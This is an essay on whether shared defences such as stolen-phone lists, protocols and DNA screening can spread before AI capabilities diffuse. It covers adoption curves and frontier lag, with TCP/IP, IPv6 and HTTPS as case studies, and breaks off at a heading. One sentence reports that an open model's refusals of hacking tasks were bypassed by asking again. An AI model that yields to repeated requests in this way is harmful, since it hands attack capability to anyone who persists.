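# Can shared defences spread faster than the AI capabilities they guard against?

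## What has to spread, what it races against, and how both are measured

Defensive coordination infrastructure is a protocol, standard, registry or shared service that reduces a danger only when many independent parties use it. For example, if only one mobile network blocks the phones on a shared list of stolen phones, thieves lose little, because buyers can use the phones on another network. Theft becomes unprofitable only when most networks block them. The protocols that secure internet traffic also need many users to be effective, as do the screening of synthetic DNA orders and many proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, such as common labels for AI-generated content.

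Defences like these tend to take years to spread. The capabilities they guard against are spreading too, and those that come from AI can pass from one company's servers to anyone with rented hardware in less than a year. A well-designed defence may therefore still come too late. To judge whether it will, we need estimates of how fast adoption grows and how fast the threat arrives, and a rule for comparing them.

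Many protections work without wide adoption. A hospital that backs up its records, or an AI company that filters its own model's outputs, gets most of the benefit whatever others do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner sketches some preparations for AI-assisted biological attacks, which include both this kind of protection and the kind that needs many organisations to act. One government can stockpile protective equipment by spending money. Screening access to key materials is harder because a buyer turned away by one seller can try the next, so many firms must each decide to screen.

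The adoption share is the fraction of a stated population that uses the defence, so it depends on which population is counted. Suppose ten large phone networks serve 80% of subscribers and two hundred small ones serve the rest. When only the ten large networks have adopted the defence, the adoption share is 80% of subscribers but under 5% of networks, and a press release is likely to quote the higher figure.

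### Favouring defensive technology

The best-known version of the idea of deliberately speeding up protective technology is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, coined the term. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains each part by describing what happens without it. Without the preference for defence, attack stays easy, and the world faces either a standing risk of catastrophe or a ruler who seizes power by offering protection. Without decentralisation, the central authority may itself be the source of the danger; Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Without acceleration, whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing gets ahead of those who stopped. Buterin grants that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation,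 but doubts that it can work forever.

D/acc has no central authority behind it, so it depends more on voluntary adoption than a state programme would. This makes it vulnerable to the objection that there is too little time, which Buterin calls the most compelling he received. The critics who raise it, from the AI safety community, accept that half a century would be enough to build the defences. But they expect it to take perhaps three years for AI to match human abilities generally, and three more for it to far exceed them. Buterin responds by considering ways to slow the threat as well. He would start with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If liability proved too weak, he would support hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

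Defensive technologies are hard to identify. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI systems are not intrinsically offensive or defensive. The pattern recognition that spots an intruder on a network can also help an intruder design an attack that looks normal. The same system may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, depending on who has access, how easily they can modify it, and what rules govern it. Software that resists tampering also poses a political difficulty, because it protects a dictator's surveillance system as well as it protects a bank.

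A narrower test avoids most of these problems. It asks whether a particular danger falls as more of a particular population adopts the defence. The stolen-phone list passes this test. It also lets its operator disconnect a dissident's phone, a real drawback that a society can weigh separately.

### How adoption grows

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice through the population that could use it, as distinct from its invention or standardisation. Plotted against time, the adoption share often traces an S, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The economist Zvi Griliches found this shape in 1957 in the spread of hybrid corn across the United States, and he described each region's curve with a starting date, a slope and a ceiling. Web encryption followed a broadly similar curve. The usual formula is the logistic:

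A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the adoption share at time t, and L is the level at which the curve flattens out. The midpoint t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of L, and the growth rate k sets the curve's steepness. If L is below 100%, it is a plateau, where adoption stops rising without new pressure.

The formula follows from assuming that growth at any moment is proportional both to the number of people who have already adopted, since others copy them, and to the fraction of eventual adopters who have not yet done so. In symbols, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L). Early on, most eventual adopters remain, so growth is close to exponential. With k = 0.8 a year, a small adoption share doubles about every ten months. Growth then slows towards zero as fewer people are left to adopt.

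Rearranged, the formula is k(t − t₀) = ln(A/(L − A)), which gives the time between any two levels. The right-hand side is −ln 9 at 10% of the final level and +ln 9 at 90%, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k years. That is about eleven years when the growth rate k is 0.4, five and a half when it is 0.8, and a little over two when it is 2.

Those percentages are percentages of L, which optimistic forecasts often overlook. If adoption will level off at 60% of websites, then "90% complete" means 54% of websites, and a defence that needs 90% of websites will never reach its target. A plateau only just above the target also delays reaching it. With k = 0.8, going from 5% to 90% takes 6.4 years if everyone eventually adopts, and 7.2 years if adoption levels off at 95%. The early part of a curve gives almost no information about L, because at 5% adoption a technology heading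 for 40% looks much the same as one heading for 100%.

The curve results from individual decisions to adopt. A product has a network effect when its value to each user rises with the number of other users, as with telephones. Shared defences usually have strong network effects, so the first parties to adopt pay the full cost for a fraction of the protection. Suppose checking the stolen-phone list costs a phone network 3 units a year and brings it a benefit of 10 units multiplied by the share of networks that check. At 10% adoption, a member gains 1 unit and pays 3, so it would do better to leave. At 30% it breaks even, and above 30% the benefit exceeds the cost. The critical mass, the share beyond which adoption sustains itself, is therefore 30%.

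The logistic curve has no such threshold. Its growth is positive from the first adopter, so it suits a defence that has already passed critical mass or one that somebody is pushing. The push may come from a gatekeeper, such as a regulator or a large buyer, that makes adoption a condition of access, or from a default, a setting that applies unless the user changes it. Either can turn a flat curve into a steep one within months, and extrapolating from the flat part will not predict the change.

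Adoption is also limited by the installed base, the equipment and software already in use, which owners must upgrade or replace. Suppose a defence needs new hardware, and the hardware lasts ten years, with a tenth wearing out each year. If every replacement includes the defence, adoption rises by ten percentage points a year, so reaching 90% takes at least nine years unless owners scrap working machines. Software updates avoid this limit where the old machines can run them. Until the replacement is finished, there is a period of partial deployment, when only some parties have adopted the defence. Its benefits may be small during this period, while everyone still has to support the old system.

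### How much coverage is enough

Needed coverage is the share of adoption at which a defence delivers the protection claimed for it. It varies enormously, and the standard framework for explaining why comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He asked how separate contributions combine into the protection everybody shares.

In a weakest-link case, the smallest contribution decides the outcome. Hirshleifer pictured a low-lying island where each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are, so coverage has to be close to 100%. In a total-effort case, contributions add up. Each household that stops burning coal removes some smoke from the town's air, whatever its neighbours do, so half the coverage brings roughly half the benefit. In a best-shot case, only the largest contribution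 counts. If several countries try to deflect an approaching asteroid, one success saves everybody. Best-shot protection does not have to spread, so it is outside the race, although it may require one very capable actor.

Real defences often sit between these cases, with a threshold somewhere in the middle. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which 60% of people wear a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. That is enough to bring transmission below one new case per case, so the outbreak dies out. The threshold is that low only because air filters, installed in most buildings long before, already prevent much of the transmission.

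How well a partial defence works also depends on the opponent. Burglars, hackers and buyers of forbidden materials can search for a gap and move through it, which pushes any shared defence towards the weakest-link case. A virus does not search, and every protected person slows it a little. If the stolen-phone list covers 80% of subscribers, it may ruin a local thief but barely trouble a gang that ships phones abroad. Corsi and colleagues argue that with AI, exploiting an existing vulnerability takes less coordination and planning than defending everything, which requires more collaboration between parties and constant adaptation.

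### How fast the frontier moves

The threat's timing has two parts. The frontier date is when a leading AI model first has the dangerous capability. Frontier lag is the time from that date until many actors can use the capability, including through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The most widely used measure of the general pace of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, based on its results on more than a hundred software tasks. In 2025, METR published its first estimate, that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of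 the doubling time are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses METR's data, estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

Task length is an imperfect measure of AI capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was almost flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Models passed the easy range some time ago, so recent doublings in task length represent more real progress than earlier ones. Task length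 is also reaching its limit as a measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the rest of the title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

For hacking, a narrower and more useful measure is the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, and that newer models then exceeded the revised projection too. A five-year defence plan based on the November estimate would have been out of date within three months.

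Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. Single benchmarks give a sense of what these rates mean. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, scores on a test of visual and spatial reasoning built from photographs of IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

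### How long the frontier stays exclusive

Estimates of frontier lag in late 2026 range from about three months to about seven. The newest comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models had similar lags when they were released, with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

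Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier frontier models, and found an average lag of four months. It counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The stricter measure looks more accurate, because the average gap in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's task lengths. It also estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up within a year, but Epoch AI's two averages don't show the lag shrinking.

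In cybersecurity the lag seems somewhat longer, and it has varied. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks is a 32-step corporate break-in that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the break-in. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

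*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that by October the successor, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. This may partly reflect a jump in the capability of closed models. When two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, arrived in April 2026, AISI recorded one of the largest increases in cyber capability it had seen. It cautioned that the narrower gap it had found did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. GLM-5.3 still scored just below both models in the October results that Mantell and Stewart report.

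These figures don't measure exactly what a defender wants to know. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that published comparisons overstate their abilities and that the true lag is longer. Laboratories also keep some models to themselves, so a capability may exist for months before its public frontier date, but that helps defenders only if the laboratory tells them. On the other hand, the lag could be shorter than measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, as a determined attacker would. Built-in refusals offered little protection, since DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, only occasionally declined a hacking task, and asking again a few times was enough. A long run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,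 although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

### Why capabilities spread at all

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the spread of AI capabilities to the falling cost of training. In their model, hardware prices determine how many computing operations an investment buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations produce. Performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment, f_h converts investment into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

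The improvement has two consequences, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so those with the largest budgets move ahead again (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else, which gives defenders some warning. But where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leaders stop improving and the others catch up.

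Their figures also give a rough estimate of how long the warning would be if capabilities spread only through falling costs. Hardware price performance doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these halve the cost of a fixed performance roughly every six and a half months, and the ImageNet prices imply nearly the same rate. An actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need between six and seven halvings to afford the same performance, which would take about three and a half years.

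The observed lag is a matter of months. Most of the difference presumably comes from another route that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which a well-funded developer trains a model close to the frontier and publishes its parameters. Publication spares everyone else the cost of training and cannot be undone. Frontier lag therefore depends partly on the business decisions of a handful of companies. It could lengthen considerably if they stopped releasing their best models, or vanish suddenly if someone stole a leading one.

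### The adaptation window

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is about what society does with the interval. It describes a chain from a capability's development to its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and a wider impact. Many AI safety measures act on development and diffusion, by changing what a model can do or who can have it. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become less feasible as the number of capable developers grows, and they call for adaptation, which means accepting that the capability will spread and reducing the damage.

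Adaptation can act at three points in the chain. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details hard to find. It can defend against it with training, warning tools and tight limits on who may open sensitive files. It can also plan a remedy, such as planting false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't tell which to believe. Most shared defences belong to avoidance or defence. Proposals to track AI chips act earlier, on development and diffusion, and help by delaying the capabilities that the defences guard against.

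Toner calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that watching a few enormous computing clusters is enough to follow the most advanced AI in the world, but that a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to develop every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor ordinary soil. Permanent restriction would become more intrusive and less effective over time, so she would use restriction only to gain time and put the main effort into preparing.

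Pilz and colleagues start their critical period when a large developer discovers a harmful capability. Toner starts the buffer earlier, when a clear forecast of the capability exists, and counts better forecasting and modest delays to wide release as the two ways to lengthen it. The lag is now only a few months, so the time available for defence depends mostly on which starting point is used. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses "adaptation lag" to mean safety and governance measures falling behind fast-changing capabilities. It estimates that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. Current estimates of frontier lag are all far shorter than that, so the warning has to come before a frontier developer reaches the capability.

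Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short anyway. Several threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, giving attackers the capability with no lag.

### The race condition

A defence is in time if it reaches needed coverage before the frontier date plus the frontier lag:

time to needed coverage ≤ time to frontier date + frontier lag

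In a hypothetical case, 5% of the population uses a defence today, its growth rate is k = 0.8 a year with no plateau below 100%, and it needs 90% coverage. On the logistic scale, 5% is −ln 19 and 90% is +ln 9, a distance of 5.14. Dividing by 0.8 gives 6.4 years. If the dangerous capability is two years from appearing in a leading model and will be widely available nine months after that, the deadline is 2.75 years away. Meeting it would take a growth rate of 5.14 / 2.75, or about 1.9 a year, more than twice the actual rate. At k = 0.8, coverage will be about 32% at the deadline. It would have to be 50% today to reach 90% in time at that rate.

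The answer depends heavily on needed coverage:

| Needed coverage | Years to reach it from 5%, at k = 0.8 | k required to reach it in 2.75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 2.7 |

The same defence against the same threat arrives just in time if 30% adoption is enough, but more than six years late if the opponent can find the last 1% without it. It helps to know which row applies before arguing about growth rates, but the promoters of a standard seldom say which one does.

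Cutting the lag from nine months, which is generous by the standards of late 2026, to four raises the required growth rate only from 1.9 to 2.2. If the lag stays at nine months but the frontier date is a year later, the required rate falls to 1.4. AI that also helps the defenders could raise k itself. A defence that waits for proof of the danger has almost no hope of spreading in time. If work begins at 5% adoption on the day the capability appears, and the lag is six months, reaching 90% in time takes a growth rate of about 10 a year. At that rate, adoption goes from 10% to 90% of the population in a little over five months.

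## The switch to TCP/IP in 1983 and the slow move to IPv6

In 1983 the ARPANET, the research network that became the internet, replaced its original protocol, NCP, with TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, including how long an address is, where in the message it goes, and what a machine sends back when a message arrives. The switch took about a year and a half from the publication of the plan. Network operators have spent more than 25 years on a second change, from version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) to version 6 (IPv6). Engineers completed the first full IPv6 specification in 1998, and a little under half of internet users can use it today.

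These cases show how a protocol spreads when it works only between parties that both have it. Neither change was mainly a defence, and no attacker was hunting for machines that had not converted, so the cases can't show whether danger speeds up adoption or how much protection a half-adopted defence gives. The comparison between them is also far from controlled, because the ARPANET had a few hundred machines and a government department in charge, while today's internet has billions of devices and no central authority.

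### Replacing NCP

Each computer on the ARPANET, called a host, connected to a small switching computer called an IMP, which carried its messages across the network. Huston (2022) points out in *IPv6* that NCP's 8-bit addresses limited the network to 256 nodes. NCP was also a poor fit for the radio and satellite networks that the Defense Department was building, and work on a protocol for all of them began in 1973. The result, TCP/IP, used longer addresses and a different procedure for opening a connection, so a host running only NCP could not communicate with one running only TCP/IP.

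In July 1980, Haughney (1980) told the ARPANET's sites in *ARPANET Newsletter* that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had made the new protocols standard on all its networks, and that NCP, the old protocol, would be removed within three years. Haughney was a major at the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the ARPANET.

The detailed plan followed in November 1981. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (RFC 801; Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch. Every organisation with a host had to start work by January 1982, and new hosts were to use only TCP/IP. Postel expected most hosts to be ready by July 1982 and the last to finish that November.

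During the changeover, a few relay hosts that ran both protocols connected the TCP-only machines to the NCP-only ones. Using them was tedious. Someone on a TCP-only machine who wanted to use an NCP-only machine had to log in to the relay and then log in again from there. To fetch a file, they had to copy it to the relay and then to their own machine.

Postel estimated the burden on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, which gives the number of pairs that could not communicate directly. If the 200 existing hosts split evenly, there would be 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. If most NCP hosts added TCP/IP while keeping NCP, the number would peak at 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982. Postel called these figures speculative, but they show why it helped for hosts to run both protocols for a while. The relays were due to close on the cut-off date,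 so sites could not rely on them indefinitely.

### Enforcing the date

An e-mail digest with notes by Muuss and Postel mentions a claim that there was no technical way to force sites off NCP. Postel replied that a simple change to the IMPs' program would make them discard all NCP traffic. The network's managers blocked NCP this way three times in late 1982, for four hours on 1 October, 24 hours on 15 November, and 48 hours on 13 and 14 December. A host that tried to use NCP got back a code meaning "administratively prohibited". The newsletter that Haughney had started carried the warning "the end of the world is near!" for anyone without TCP/IP.

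Many sites were still not ready. According to notices from Carnegie Mellon University, collected in *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (Nedved, Wactlar and colleagues, 1982), one of the university's four operating systems fully supported TCP/IP on 23 December, one supported it partly, and two did not support it at all. The university had reasonably stable TCP/IP connections with only five other sites, and its staff expected months of poor service.

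The managers kept to the date but allowed exceptions. A site could ask the network's programme office for more time if it gave a justification and a conversion schedule. Malis (2020), in *Question*, describes spending New Year's Day at the control centre, switching off NCP for one unapproved host after another and taking calls from unhappy site managers. The office's list of 13 January had 44 exempt addresses, 25 of which had to convert by 1 February and nearly all the rest by 1 May. The list included two of Carnegie Mellon's machines and the machine of the information centre that distributed the newsletter.

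Participants later remembered a tidier transition. Chiappa (2018), in *Grace Hopper, Unix epoch, ARPAnet converted to TCP/IP*, recalls that most hosts were running both protocols before the switch date. The best check is a survey from a month after that date, Smallberg's (1983) *Who talks TCP?*, which tried to connect to every address in the official host table. According to the recount in BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority*, 115 of the 200 ARPANET addresses accepted a TCP login connection. Another 40 seemed to be dead, though the machines may only have been turned off. Excluding those, the share is 72%. Adoption on the ARPANET had therefore passed half by early February 1983 and presumably passed nine tenths in the spring. Alex McKenzie, writing in the same exchange as Malis, dates the end of the conversion to June 1983. Some of the new software was still faulty in August,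 when DDN News warned that hosts with bad versions might lose contact once the network split in two that October.

The cut-off worked because the people who set it also controlled the IMPs, the switches that carried everyone's traffic. A site could keep NCP on its own computer, but it could not make the IMPs deliver the messages. That control did not extend beyond the ARPANET. The host table also listed 128 addresses on other networks, and BTW Media notes that the agency could not order all of their operators to convert.

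The ARPANET's small size also helped, because Malis could handle the exceptions by telephone. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* puts the network at some 400 hosts, more than Smallberg's table supports, and argues that a total shutoff like this would be impossible on today's internet. These two cases alone can't show how much of the speed came from the authority and how much from the size.

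### Running out of addresses

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. *The IPv6 transition* (2024), by Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, recounts that the internet was doubling in size every year by 1990. According to one forecast, medium-sized address blocks would run out in 1994. Engineers gained about ten years by handing out addresses in blocks that better fit each network's needs, applying stricter rules and letting devices share addresses. For the long term, in 1994 the IETF, the internet's standards body, chose IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses and otherwise changes little. According to Huston's *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025), nobody in the early 1990s could conceive of a transition lasting more than five years.

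IPv6 is not backward compatible. A machine with only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6, because an IPv4 message has no room for a 128-bit address. Any protocol with longer addresses would have had this problem, as TCP/IP did in 1983. The IETF also chose the same solution as in 1983. Devices and networks would run both versions side by side, an arrangement called dual stack, and use IPv6 whenever the other end had it. Once everyone had IPv6, they would turn IPv4 off.

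A dual-stack device runs both versions, so it still needs an IPv4 address, or a share of one. The plan therefore depended on finishing the transition before IPv4 addresses ran out. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, so an early adopter bore the expense of running a second protocol and got very little for it. Software makers had no reason to support IPv6 on computers that lacked it, and internet providers had no reason to carry it if no software used it. Operating system makers moved first, but their users' providers still carried only IPv4. Engineers then tried wrapping IPv6 messages inside IPv4 ones. One method failed in 20–30% of attempts and another in about 40%, which damaged IPv6's reputation.

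IPv6 was meant to keep the internet from running out of addresses, but it had barely been deployed when the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. A year later, deployment had reached only 0.5%.

### The workaround

The internet kept growing anyway, mostly because of network address translation (NAT). A home router with NAT has one public address and gives each device a private one. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own and adds a port number, a 16-bit label that it can match to the laptop. The reply comes back to that port, and the router passes it on to the laptop. Because there are about 65,000 port numbers, one public address can serve many devices. Some internet providers add a second layer of NAT, which puts many households behind one address. Websites share addresses too, since a browser now names the requested site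 when it opens an encrypted connection. By late 2024, about 20 billion devices were using some 3 billion visible IPv4 addresses, or about seven per address.

A provider can install NAT and benefit the same day, whatever other networks do, while IPv6 becomes useful only as others adopt it. Each new NAT also makes IPv6 less urgent. The spread of IPv6 even helps networks that stay on IPv4, because traffic that moves to IPv6 frees IPv4 capacity. There is little sign of a shortage in the market for IPv4 addresses. The price of an address rose steeply in 2021, then fell, and held steady at roughly $30 to $40 in 2024.

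The ARPANET's relays were also a workaround, but they were clumsy and the network's managers could shut them down, whereas nobody could shut down NAT. The IETF refused for years to standardise NAT, partly because it feared appearing to endorse it. Manufacturers sold it anyway, and because each built it differently, programmers had to write extra code to handle the differences.

### How far IPv6 has spread

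IPv6 deployment rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018, according to Huston's figures for APNIC. On the logistic curve with no plateau, that is a growth rate k of about 0.6 a year. Growth then slowed, with k averaging only about 0.15 a year between 2018 and 2026. Deployment was just over a third in late 2024, whereas extending the curve from 2018 would have given 50% by mid-2020 and 90% by early 2024.

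By Google's count, the share of its users who reach it over IPv6 passed 40% on 30 April 2022, up from 35% a year earlier (Ford, 2022, *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone*). It took almost four more years to pass 50%, first doing so on 28 March 2026, at 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). Huston fits a straight line to APNIC's measurements since January 2020 and extends it, reaching 100% in late 2045. Huston presents this only as what happens if nothing changes, and the recent slowdown in Google's figures suggests that it could take longer.

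APNIC's measurement is lower than Google's. In April 2026 it put the share of the world's internet users who could use IPv6 at 42%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains the gap. APNIC tests people's connections through online advertisements, then weights each country's result by its estimated number of internet users. India, China and Indonesia therefore count for more than they do in Google's figure, which is based on visitors to Google. The two sources generally agree about individual countries, so most of the difference probably comes from the weighting. In a comment on the article, Jordi Palet argues that Google's figure is too low because it leaves out China, where adoption is rising fast, and that the true figure may exceed 65%. But APNIC gives China a large weight, and its total is still lower than Google's.

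Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites, also had IPv6 below half at the time of Google's record, according to Network World's *IPv6 may briefly have accounted for more than half of internet traffic* (2026). Ford's organisation, the Internet Society, averages data from Google, APNIC, Cloudflare and Facebook and gets 43%.

A count of traffic can give a much lower figure than a count of users. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that Google's number reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect to each other. Palet's comment offers a partial explanation. The biggest video and software companies, which have adopted IPv6, keep copies of their files inside internet providers' networks, so a popular video may cross an exchange only once to reach thousands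 of viewers.

### Who moved quickly

Countries vary widely around the worldwide average. Ford gives 73% for France, 72% for India and 65% for Saudi Arabia, but 17% for Italy, 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt.

Mobile networks account for much of the early growth in IPv6. Running both protocols on a third-generation (3G) network was too expensive, so operators put the first wave of smartphones on IPv4 and later behind NAT. The 4G design let them run both at no additional cost, and operators began installing it at about the time the central address pool ran out. Companies building new networks had even more reason to choose IPv6, because it could lower their total costs and they had no earlier investment to recover. APNIC cites the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio as the most notable example. Established providers still wanted a return on the working IPv4 networks they had already paid for.

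In the United States, IPv6 use rose quickly at first and then stayed level from mid-2019 until at least late 2024. A straight-line projection of worldwide use to 2045 does not show this apparent plateau.

### Does the transition need to finish?

Huston thinks the deeper cause of the plateau is that addresses no longer matter much. IPv6's designers wanted every device to have its own permanent address, so that any two could communicate directly. Today most people use services that large companies copy onto servers near their users. A phone looks up a service by name, the domain name system directs it to a nearby copy, and the encrypted connection confirms that the server belongs to the owner of the name. Neither the phone nor the service needs a unique address for this. Huston asks why unique addresses should be restored if the internet can do without them for thirty years.

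Some of Huston's readers dispute that the internet is working. One replied that NAT suits the web and little else, because two ordinary devices now can't easily communicate without a large company in between. Huston shared some of this frustration but saw no one with the power to reverse the change. Another pointed out that when hundreds of customers share an address, a website can't easily tell them from a malicious bot, so it blocks them or makes them solve puzzles.

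The regional registries defend the transition's progress. APNIC's 2026 article, published on the same blog as Huston's, rejects the idea that taking so long to reach 50% is a "systemic failure". It argues that the internet is not a "command economy", so progress will be uneven when thousands of companies each decide when to invest. It adds that IPv4 now depends on so many layers of translation that keeping it is no simpler than moving to IPv6. *IPv6 reaches a turning point*, from the Latin American registry LACNIC, goes further and says that a business that stays on IPv4 alone is choosing slower and less reliable service for its customers. It cites Google's 50% figure as support, taking it to mean that most smartphones and home routers in Latin America already use IPv6. But that figure is a worldwide average, and countries range from 4% to 73%, so it can't show how widely Latin America uses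 IPv6.

APNIC's case explains why the first half of the move to IPv6 took so long, but it gives the remaining providers little reason to hurry. How much that matters depends on the goal. If the goal was a protocol that works on a global scale, IPv6 has succeeded. By Huston's stricter test, the transition is complete when a provider can offer a viable service without IPv4. That requires close to 100% of websites to be available over IPv6, because customers will notice every site they can't reach. In late 2024, only 47% of the thousand most popular websites were available over IPv6.

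## How the web moved to encrypted connections

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, introduced it in the mid-1990s along with SSL, the underlying encryption protocol, since replaced by TLS. Twenty years later, most page loads were still unencrypted. Adoption then rose quickly, and by about 2020 HTTPS carried 95–99% of page visits in Google Chrome.

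A website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors immediately, whatever other sites do, because browsers have supported it since the 1990s. This makes HTTPS easier to spread than TCP/IP or IPv6, which do little for a machine until other machines have them too. But web users are fully protected only if every site they visit uses HTTPS, and browsers can't start refusing unencrypted pages until nearly all sites have switched. Securing the whole web therefore depended on millions of site owners.

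### What encryption protects against

A request for a web page passes through many machines, such as a café's Wi-Fi router and the internet provider's equipment. With plain HTTP, whoever controls one of them can read the page and change it on the way. *Let’s Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) lists governments that spy on and censor traffic, internet providers that profile their customers and insert adverts, and network devices that add malicious code. An attacker can also send the browser to a different page, which may install malware or imitate a bank. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), software for this is readily available, and attackers have used unencrypted connections to break into chosen targets' devices.

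HTTPS encrypts traffic, detects any changes to it, and confirms that the browser has reached the right server. That confirmation depends on a certificate, a file that links a domain name to a public key, the published half of a pair of cryptographic keys. A certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the domain and then signs the certificate. When a browser connects, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks that the name matches, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the signature traces back to a CA on its own trusted list. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on a fresh key to encrypt everything that follows. The CAs, the certificates and the browsers' rules about them make up the web's public key infrastructure.

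Someone watching the network can often still see which site a person is visiting and how much data the site sends. A certificate also doesn't show that a site is legitimate. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019.

### Two decades below half, then a steep climb

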